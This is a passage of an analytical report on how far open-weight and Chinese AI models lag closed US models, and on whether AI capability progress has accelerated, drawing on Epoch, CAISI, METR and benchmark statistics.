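| Chinese | DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | April 2026 | Item response theory, 16 benchmarks | 8 months | Not given |
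| Chinese | GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | June 2026 | Item response theory, 15 benchmarks | 6 months | Shorter, but on different tests |

Closed or US models are ahead in every row. Open-weight and Chinese models were probably several months behind in mid-2026, but the estimates are too mixed to show whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

### Two overlapping groups

The best open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, but some strong Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are American. Epoch AI's data lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through its provider, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 as open-weight. On Arena in March, the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5, scored 1,454.

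The difference between the Chinese and open-weight lags was larger a few years ago. Epoch AI puts Chinese models 7 months behind on average since 2023, more than twice the lag it found for open-weight models up to October 2025. One likely reason is that Meta, a US company, made some of the best open-weight models of 2023 and 2024. The analysis of 17 benchmarks in the table supports this. Excluding non-Chinese open-weight models makes the lag notably longer before July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, but hardly changes it from then on.

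### When has a model caught up?

Epoch AI's estimate of a 4-month lag depends on a generous rule. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent day on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that day. To test for significance, Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark scores and refitted the index. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch counted it as plausibly caught up.

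When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher ECI estimate, the average lag rose from 4 months to 6. This 2-month increase is larger than the 1-month rise since Epoch's October 2025 estimate. The 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models fits the stricter rule better, since Epoch finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and closed models therefore need almost 7 months to gain 8 points.

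The 5% rule also makes the measured lag shorter when scores are noisier. Suppose an open-weight model is 4 points behind a closed one. If the standard error of the difference is 2 points, the open-weight model comes out ahead in about 2% of resamples, so it doesn't count as caught up. If the standard error is 3 points, it comes out ahead in about 9% and does count. An open-weight model can therefore look closer to the frontier because it has fewer test results.

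The estimated lag also depends on which date analysts count from. Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag is 8.4 months counting from GPT-5's release and 5 months counting from Gemini 3 Pro's. Epoch's method resembles the second calculation because it counts from when the frontier rose above the new model's score. Evaluators who say that a new model performs like GPT-5, and then give GPT-5's age as the lag, are using the first.

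### Counting threshold crossings

The analysis of 17 benchmarks keeps the benchmarks separate instead of fitting one index. Its method has five steps:

1. Set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points.
2. For each threshold, find the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross it.
3. Count the months between their release dates, and assign the result to the date of the open-weight model.
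4. Reject the result if the benchmark's owners never tested a major model that would probably have crossed first and changed the lag significantly. If the same two models are first at several thresholds on one benchmark, count them only once.
5. Draw a smoothed trend through the remaining results, with separate lines for private and public benchmarks.

OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several benchmark thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed some of the same ones in January 2025. Each of these benchmarks therefore gives a lag of about 4.3 months as of January 2025. The full analysis includes about 110 such results. The lag was smallest around R1's release and has grown since on both private and public benchmarks.

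Averaging lags across score thresholds can give a longer lag than comparing the best scores. Suppose closed models first cross 20% in January, 25% in April and 30% in July, with the July model scoring 33%. If the first good open-weight model scores 32% in October, it crosses all three thresholds at once, with lags of 9, 6 and 3 months. The average lag is 6 months, although closed models reached 32% only 3 months earlier. Kimi K2.5's lag of about 10 months on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles arose in this way, although the model was closer than that to the frontier.

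These longer lags are still informative, because users waited 9 months for an open-weight model that could score 20%. But they also depend partly on how often open-weight developers release models. An open-weight model released in March with a score of 22% would have cut the first lag to 2 months, even if the October model had been the same.

Step 4 requires judgement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 first decided which results to keep, and the human analysts overruled some of its decisions, always to include more results. The analysts published their data and reasons, so others can check how much the trend depends on those decisions.

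The first model to cross a threshold has often scored above its true level by luck, a bias known as the winner's curse. This affects both open and closed models, but it favours the group with more models on the benchmark, usually the closed one. If scores have a random error of 2 points, the best of ten equally capable models will score on average about 3.1 points above its true level, and the best of three about 1.7. If the frontier rises by 2 points a month, this 1.4-point difference makes open models' lag look about three weeks longer.

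### Why private benchmarks show longer lags

The lag is nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. One explanation is that open-weight developers tune their models more to public tests, perhaps for financial reasons. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, high scores on the Artificial Analysis index and similar measures directly affect the share price of Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. But many other companies also buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind.

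The way evaluators run open-weight models may also contribute. Owners of private benchmarks often avoid Chinese developers' servers because they don't want to reveal their tasks. They use other hosts that promise not to keep the data, but some of these hosts run the models badly, which would lower open-weight scores mainly on private benchmarks. This can't be the whole explanation, though. CAISI runs the models on its own servers and checks that it can reproduce some of the developers' published scores, yet it still finds long lags.

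Closed models may have had an advantage on some of the private tests too. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and companies that run closed models received ARC-AGI tasks whenever someone tested those models through their servers. If either kind of access raised closed models' scores, the lag measured on private tests overstates how far open-weight models are behind.

The type of task could also matter. Reasoning benchmarks have the longest lags of any category in the analysis, but all three are private, so the data can't show whether open-weight models do worse because the tests are private or because the models are weaker at that kind of reasoning.

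### The small gap on Arena

Stanford HAI's claim that the gap had "effectively closed" is based on votes from Arena. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points there and the best Chinese model had 1,464. Stanford describes this 39-point lead as 2.7%.

That percentage has little meaning, because the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the expected win rates would stay the same, but the lead would become 8.4%. The percentage also depends on which model's rating the lead is divided by. Stanford HAI gives the 49-point lead of closed over open-weight models as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another. Dividing by the closed model's rating gives the first figure, and dividing by the open-weight model's rating gives the second.

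The expected win rate is more useful. It was about 56% for the US model both in March and in late November, when Gemini 4 Carbon led Kimi K3 by 39 points, so the US lead had not shrunk.

Large differences in capability can look modest on Arena, so a win rate of 56% doesn't necessarily mean that two models are close. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best open-weight model, Vicuna-13B, by 174 points, which is an expected win rate of 73%, even though Vicuna was far weaker. Easy questions from visitors can hide much of such a difference.

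Stanford HAI also draws different conclusions from similar changes. The open-weight gap grew from a low of 7 points in August 2024 to 49 in March 2026, and Stanford HAI says it "reopened". The Chinese gap grew from a low of 5 points in February 2025 to 39, but Stanford HAI says it has effectively closed. Both gaps are still much smaller than in 2023.

### What CAISI found

CAISI also uses item response theory, but it estimates the difficulty of individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It gives equal weight to each subject area and to each benchmark within an area. CAISI is part of the US government, but it chose its overall set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes it harder to favour US models by selecting tests.

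Its scale is like Arena's in that 400 points mean a tenfold difference in odds, but these are the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should have a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. These differences are much larger than the Arena votes suggest.

There are at least four estimates of how far behind V4 Pro was. The third comes from DeepSeek's technical paper, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

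| Evidence | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own assessment | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3–6 months |
| CAISI's tests | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

CAISI compares V4 Pro with GPT-5 and measures the lag from GPT-5's release, which tends to give a longer estimate than Epoch's method. But the trend lines CAISI fits to the leading US and Chinese models are also roughly 8 months apart.

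The individual benchmarks show where V4 Pro was behind Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Subject | Public? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | −17 |
| PortBench | Software | No | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | Yes | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Yes | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | Yes | 90% | 91% | −1 |
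| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 97% | 92% | +5 |

V4 Pro kept up in science and mathematics, where several tests are nearly saturated, and fell behind in cybersecurity, software and abstract reasoning. The use of private tests explains only part of this pattern, because V4 Pro was also 14 points behind on the public cybersecurity test.

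The size of the gap also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. V4 Pro is 4.8 points behind on a plain average of the nine benchmarks, but 7.7 points behind if each of the five subjects counts equally, because the three mathematics tests then count as one subject. Across the four subjects other than abstract reasoning, the gap is 5.3 points.

CAISI's next assessment, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that this open-weight Chinese model, from June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That is a lag of about 6 months, compared with about 8 for V4 Pro. But GLM-5.2 was not much better than V4 Pro on the eight benchmarks used for both. It was 7 points ahead on CTF-Archive and within about 2 points on each of the others. CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning, and added a test of developing cyber attacks, so some of the apparent catching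 up may have come from the change in tests.

The lag was shorter in cyber. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had similar capabilities to Opus 4.6, which came out just over 4 months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks and finds that the lag is narrowing.

CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3 together. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading US models reached 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3 therefore closed about a third of the gap in steps between GLM-5.2 and the US models, but probably less of the gap in capability, because the later steps take more work and specialist knowledge.

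The gap may be smaller for attackers than these results suggest. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the closed models' cyber capabilities with their developers' system-level safeguards turned off. The public versions have those safeguards on and may refuse to help. GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten attack-development tasks that CAISI used to check for refusals, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards.

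### Catching up in cycles

SemiAnalysis argues that the gap moves in cycles, so analysts should not draw a single trend line through several years. A leading company develops a new kind of model and pulls ahead. Others then work out how it did this and catch up, until the next advance reopens the gap. SemiAnalysis therefore compares models separately in three eras, using different benchmarks for each.

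In the first era, which ran from 2022 to 2024, the tests were mostly short questions and small programming problems. Llama-2-70B began 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open-weight models did not close that gap until Llama 3.1 in July 2024. In the second era, DeepSeek R1 started only 12.1 points behind o1-preview on reasoning tests, and an updated R1 caught up after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, whose tests involve long tasks with software and web searches, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6. (SemiAnalysis scales the best result in each era to 100, so the points are not comparable between eras.)

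SemiAnalysis concludes that the time to catch up has halved with each era. That trend has only three points, and the latest depends on which closed model is used as the starting point. Depending on that choice, the time fell from 8.5 months to either 4.8 months, which is close to half, or 6 months, which is a drop of less than a third. SemiAnalysis starts the latest era with Opus 4.5 because it was a reliable agent, although GPT-5.2 did better on the chosen benchmarks.

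Even if the time open-weight developers take to match the first closed model of an era did halve, their current lag may not have, because closed models keep improving in the meantime. When the updated R1 matched o1-preview in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 had already been out for more than a month.

Whether and when open-weight models caught up with the first reasoning models also depends on the test. By the threshold method, the original R1 matched o1-preview on several benchmarks after 4.3 months. On SemiAnalysis' tests, R1 matched o1-preview only after an update, at 8.5 months. On WeirdML, no open-weight model had matched the o1 models by August 2025, 11 months after o1-preview.

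The cyclical account can explain some of the disagreement about whether the lag is growing, because an estimate made soon after a breakthrough will show it growing and one made late in the cycle will show it shrinking. The threshold analysis smooths results from all its benchmarks into one line, which would partly hide such cycles. But it finds that the lag has generally grown since early 2025, while SemiAnalysis finds faster catching up. SemiAnalysis uses four agentic tests for the latest era, whereas the threshold analysis covers more subjects and includes private benchmarks.

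News coverage changed direction within ten weeks. In mid-September, The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July but had since fallen to ninth as US companies released new models. By late November, Tom's Hardware warned in a headline that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months. A model's rank depends partly on how many models each company releases, so Kimi K3 could drop six places without getting worse if US companies released six models that were only slightly better.

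Release dates can also understate the lag. Closed developers often finish a model months before they release it. SemiAnalysis notes that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after training it, and estimates a delay of 114 days for the more recent Claude Fable 5. If an open-weight developer releases its models sooner after training, the gap between release dates will be shorter than the leader's technical advantage. Customers cannot use a model before its release, so for them the gap between release dates is still the right measure.

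### Why one distance may not be enough

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the difference between open and closed models as a single gap. The tasks that developers concentrate on change every 12 to 18 months, and an open model that is close to the best closed models on the current tasks may be far behind on the next. Lambert says that open-weight models are very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 but unexpectedly strong on many less prominent benchmarks.

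Lambert says followers can also keep up without copying a leader's answers. Much recent training takes place in environments, which are simulated workplaces or programming projects where software can check whether a model has succeeded. The leading US companies pay very high prices for new environments, and Chinese companies buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert thinks Chinese developers can keep up wherever someone can build an environment that resembles a test in the Artificial Analysis index.

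This suggests that a short lag on a well-known index is weak evidence of a short lag in other work. Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle more in fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where data are harder to get and tasks may depend on a company's own software. He acknowledges that there is very little evidence so far, partly because tasks in these fields are hard to evaluate.

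How Kimi K3 compares with US models also depends on the choice of benchmarks. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. SemiAnalysis says Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on its own set of agentic benchmarks, but its staff still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

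## Is AI progress speeding up?

Rescaling scores without changing their order leaves a lag in months unchanged, but even a mild rescaling may overturn a claim that progress is speeding up. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) illustrates this with the percentages 50, 73 and 88, which could be a model series' accuracies on a test in three successive years.

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | First gain | Second gain |
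|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 73% | 88% | 23 points | 15 points |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Successes per failure | 1 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

All three rows rise, so the models clearly improved. But progress slows when measured in percentage points, stays steady in log-odds and speeds up in successes per failure.

A little calculus shows why. Let x be the score on one scale and y = f(x) the score on another, where f preserves the order of scores. If x′ is the speed of progress on the first scale and x″ is its acceleration, then on the second scale:

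speed = f′(x) × x′

acceleration = f′(x) × x″ + f″(x) × (x′)²

Because f′(x) is positive, y rises whenever x does. The last term depends on how the new scale curves. Even if x rises at a constant rate (x″ = 0), y accelerates where f bends upwards and slows where it bends downwards.

A sudden change of pace depends less on the choice of scale than a gradual one. If progress suddenly doubles in speed, it does so on every smooth rescaling f, because f′(x) is the same just before and just after the change. But only a few new models a year reach the frontier, so a sudden change is hard to tell from a gradual one. An index that combines several tests may also show a sudden change where one test replaces another, even if the pace of progress stayed the same.

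### A break in 2024

The best-known evidence of a speed-up is Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which reports that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024. Epoch relaxed its usual data requirements to include older models, giving it 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It then kept only the 17 points at which the best score rose.

Epoch fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint to these points. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint and chose the one with the smallest squared errors. To measure the uncertainty, it resampled the data many times and repeated the fit.

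| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break, ECI points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break, ECI points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared them using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Two lines scored better on both. When Epoch resampled the data, two lines scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC, which is fairly good evidence for a set of 17 points. A single straight line fits poorly, but Epoch did not test a smooth exponential curve, so the pace may have changed gradually.

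The slope before the break depends a good deal on GPT-4, which scored 125.8 in March 2023. By April 2024 the frontier had reached 127.3, a gain of 1.5 points in 13 months. But the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 115 to 133, a range equal to about two years of progress at the earlier pace. If its true score was lower than 125.8, progress over the following year was faster than it looks.

The date of the break is also slightly too early for Epoch's explanation. Epoch links the speed-up to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, after the end of the interval for the break. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the fit uses two lines that have to meet, so it cannot represent a jump. The frontier rose from 132 in May 2024 to 142 in December, which may have shifted the fitted break earlier.

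### Three metrics with a speed-up and one without

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the claim more widely, using four metrics and eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions against the next six months of data, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

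| Metric | Main content | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | Speed-up |
| METR's 50% time horizon, on a log scale | Mostly software tasks | Speed-up |
| Combined maths index | School, competition and research-level mathematics | Speed-up |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual coding tasks | No speed-up; one straight line predicted best |

On the three metrics where progress sped up, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. It got broadly the same results with four ways of preparing the data, including one designed to prevent frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

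Epoch suggests that WeirdML differs because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real speed-up.

The other three metrics don't represent the full range of AI's abilities either, because they lean towards programming and mathematics. Software can check answers automatically in these fields, and developers have concentrated their training on them. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

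Progress can also speed up once without continuing to accelerate. The ECI frontier has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, while non-reasoning models have gained only 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the frontier would rise from o1's score of 142.7 in December 2024 to about 171 by December 2026. It has reached 174, but the extra 3 points equal less than three months of progress, which is too little to establish a second speed-up.

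### Doubling times and straight lines

METR's time horizons also show a speed-up, but its size depends on the period. METR's January 2026 update gives these doubling times for the 50% horizon, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

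All three rows include the newest models, so the table understates the contrast between old and new models. Dividing 196 by 89 gives a speed-up of 2.2 times. METR's original study identified a possible drop in doubling time from 7 months to 4 in 2024, which Ho and colleagues convert to a speed-up of 1.75 times. When Epoch AI fitted a breakpoint to METR's data, it found a speed-up of only 40%, starting in October 2024. These estimates all point to a speed-up but differ widely on its size, and an analyst who picks the starting year after seeing the curve can choose among them.

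The measured trend also depends on the type of task. METR's suite combines very short software tasks with longer ones. According to Lewis, fitting only the longer tasks gave a steeper trend in METR's original paper. Less rigorous measurements in many other domains also show time horizons growing exponentially, but that doesn't establish that the growth has sped up.

As with the ECI, steady gains on the capability score of Ho and colleagues, C, correspond to exponential growth in METR's horizon. Their fitted formula, with the horizon in minutes, shows how fast that growth is:

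horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

If C rises by a constant amount *s* each year, the horizon is multiplied by exp(3.69 × s) each year. Its doubling time is therefore constant:

doubling time in years = ln 2 / (3.69 × s) ≈ 0.188 / s

Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before a break in April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards. The formula converts those slopes into horizon doubling times of about 6.4 and 3.3 months. Within each period, capability rose at a steady rate while the horizon in minutes grew exponentially, so only the shorter doubling time after the break indicates a speed-up.

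Using minutes of time horizon as a direct measure of capability leads to strange conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Lewis points out that the gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so one update would count for more than all earlier progress in AI. The same update is about 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

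### How often a test for acceleration raises a false alarm

Ho and colleagues also tested on simulated data whether their method would detect an acceleration. They simulated models whose capability rose linearly until 2027 and then accelerated, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at a constant rate. In the setup they describe, 600 models are spread over ten years, and each is scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. From these scores alone, the method estimates the models' capabilities, finds the most likely breakpoint and tests whether the slope rose enough to count as an acceleration.

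With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the speed of AI progress within two to three months if all models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

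With the acceleration removed from the simulated data, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, it would be only about 2.6 times (1 / 0.38) as likely to report one when progress had accelerated as when it had not. Someone who initially thought an acceleration was 20% likely should raise that to only about 40% after the method reported one.

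Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation. On real data, they found a break in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times as steep, just short of their twofold threshold. Adding sparser data from before 2023 reduced the ratio to about 1.7.

Because the simulated benchmarks get harder at a constant rate, the simulations also leave out an important danger, which is that benchmarks could change in character at the same time as the models do.

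### Whether the intervals mean anything

Lewis argues that this may have happened in 2024, and that the problem is not limited to that case. To use a score as a measure of capability, an analyst has to infer the skill being tested from the score, and then infer whatever people care about from that skill. Both inferences can be rough if the analyst only wants to say that one model is better than another, but they must be almost exact to say how much better. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be silly to call them 50% better.

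The same objection applies to narrow skills. Lewis compares coding and mathematics to running speed in football, where a faster player is usually better but ability does not rise in proportion to speed.

Item response theory does not remove this problem, because its distances depend on the assumed S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues tested this by replacing the curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The two versions explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores and predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well, so the data do not show which version is right. Yet on a single benchmark, a rise from 50% to 73% to 88% is steady progress under the S-shaped curve and a slowdown under the straight line.

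Lewis concedes that the choice of curve mostly affects the details. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, so the general picture would look much the same on another scale. A more serious problem is that the mix of benchmarks may have shifted towards what reasoning models do well.

A hypothetical case shows how this could create the whole speed-up. Suppose that models always gain 6 points a year in knowledge and 16 in reasoning. If the early tests are 80% knowledge and 20% reasoning, and the later ones are 10% knowledge and 90% reasoning, an index that follows the tests will rise at these rates:

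early: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 16 = 8 points a year

later: 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 16 = 15 points a year

Those are almost exactly Epoch's two slopes, although neither skill improved faster than before. Real benchmarks did change around that time. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, or about twice as sharply without a statistical adjustment that pulls the estimates closer together.

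METR's suite could have a similar kink. Lewis notes that models' progress on it sped up after they had solved about a quarter of the tasks, roughly where the very short tasks end and the longer ones begin. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, scores will rise faster once models reach them, even if the models are improving steadily. The speed-ups in the ECI and METR's horizons would then both be artefacts of how the tests were put together, so their agreement would not be good evidence that progress sped up. WeirdML, the one metric without a speed-up, is a single benchmark and has no point where one set of tasks gives way to another.

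Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may only separate models more sharply, and Epoch's formula can correct for that. Non-reasoning models have also progressed more slowly, which suggests that the speed-up is not purely artificial. Some of them, such as Kimi K2 with an ECI of 140, scored in the same range as early reasoning models, so stretching that part of the scale would have made both groups appear to speed up. The benchmarks could still favour reasoning models in particular.

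The ECI's arbitrary units do not affect the ratio between two slopes, but the ratio assumes that points on the scale are comparable before and after the break. An imperfect scale can still be useful if researchers set its tests and formula in advance. This does not guarantee that the points are comparable, but it prevents anyone from choosing a scale because it shows the change in slope they want.

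The existing evidence does not quite meet that standard. Ho and colleagues showed that extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. But they built their scale afterwards and chose that month because reasoning models were about to appear.

Another option is to measure tasks by how long they take people, because an hour is the same length at both ends of a trend. If the horizon's doubling time falls from 7 months to 4, the length of tasks that models can complete is growing faster, whatever "capability" means. A uniform error in timing people would not change the doubling time. If everyone METR timed had been twice as fast, for example, all the horizons would be half as long.

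The error may not be uniform, though. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired to be timed when both groups did tasks from maintaining METR's code. If the people timed on long tasks were more skilled than those timed on short ones, the trend could bend for that reason alone. Lewis also argues that the time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so exponential growth in task length may correspond to steady growth in ability. METR's data are therefore better evidence of a speed-up in the length of software tasks AI can do than of a speed-up in its intelligence.

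### Conflicting evidence from 2026

Some evidence from 2026 counts against a speed-up. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam interprets the results on OpenAI's own research tasks as flat. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. That estimate is about a runaway process, but progress could speed up considerably without one.

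Flat results on research tasks weaken the case for a general acceleration, much as WeirdML does, but they are consistent with a rising ECI because the two measure different work. Productivity gains are also hard to infer from the headline measures. According to Lewis, METR's studies of software engineers in 2025 and 2026 found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% improvement with AI, while time horizons grew from about one hour to five.

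The answer can also depend on whether progress is measured against time or spending. The blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. For example, if an index's annual gain rises from 8 points to 15 while annual spending quadruples, progress per year nearly doubles, but progress per dollar falls by about half.

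The strongest recent evidence for a speed-up comes from inside one company, Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR estimated in a November report that progress there had about doubled. METR said it could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of an acceleration in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because the report relies on unpublished data and Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR says that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. Globaia says that METR's figure is higher than the one Anthropic published, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. A speed-up could therefore appear inside a company before it appears in the best public models, which were still improving at a steady pace in September.

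## How much independent evidence do many benchmarks provide?

Epoch found a speed-up on three metrics, but all three emphasize programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they tested unrelated skills. The same doubt applies to any large set of benchmarks, because benchmarks that tend to mislead in the same direction provide little additional evidence.

### The case for a single index

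Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. (Epoch's methods section and Epoch's *benchmark scores are well correlated* give the number of benchmarks as 15.) The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

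If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks rank a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time. The figure is 80% for benchmarks in the same category and 75% for benchmarks in different categories, so a benchmark's subject makes surprisingly little difference.

A common factor could explain this. It is a hidden quantity, such as general capability, that affects the scores on every benchmark:

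score on benchmark j = loading_j × factor + specific part_j

The loading measures how strongly a benchmark depends on the factor, and the specific part covers everything else. If the scores and the factor all have the same spread and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. For example, if every benchmark had a loading of 0.85, every correlation would be about 0.72.

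Principal component analysis (PCA) is a common way to look for such a factor. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models. The second is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8, the first component is in effect their sum, with 90% of the variance, and the second is their difference, with 10%. If every pair among 15 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73, the first component would account for about 75% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that PCA only rearranges the scores, whereas a factor model also estimates a separate error for each benchmark.

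Both methods usually find one dominant factor in AI scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) attributed 66% of the variance to this factor, compared with 40–50% in tests of human intelligence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the share at 75% in Artificial Analysis' results for 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

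*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for summarizing benchmark results with very few numbers. It uses public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. In subsets with no missing scores, two factors explained over 90% of the variation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also hid some known scores and predicted them from the rest, and the predictions were most accurate with two factors. Scores on five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-1, predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. For models released after the data used to fit the method, the median error was 4.8 points when predicting from five known scores.

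That is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to compare models with similar scores. In CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the two models scored within 5 points of each other on six of nine benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also point out that a benchmark with predictable scores may still be worth running, because it can reveal where a model fails.

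### General capability and "Claudiness"

The first component was smaller in the data behind the ECI, where Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that it captured about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and similar in size, between 0.19 and 0.30, so it looks like general capability. The second component was much smaller and only "borderline significant" compared with random data.

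The second component separates benchmarks that reward long series of actions from those that test vision or very hard mathematics.

| Benchmark | Content | Weight in second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Desktop computer use | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Desktop computer use | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
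| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a ball will fall | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

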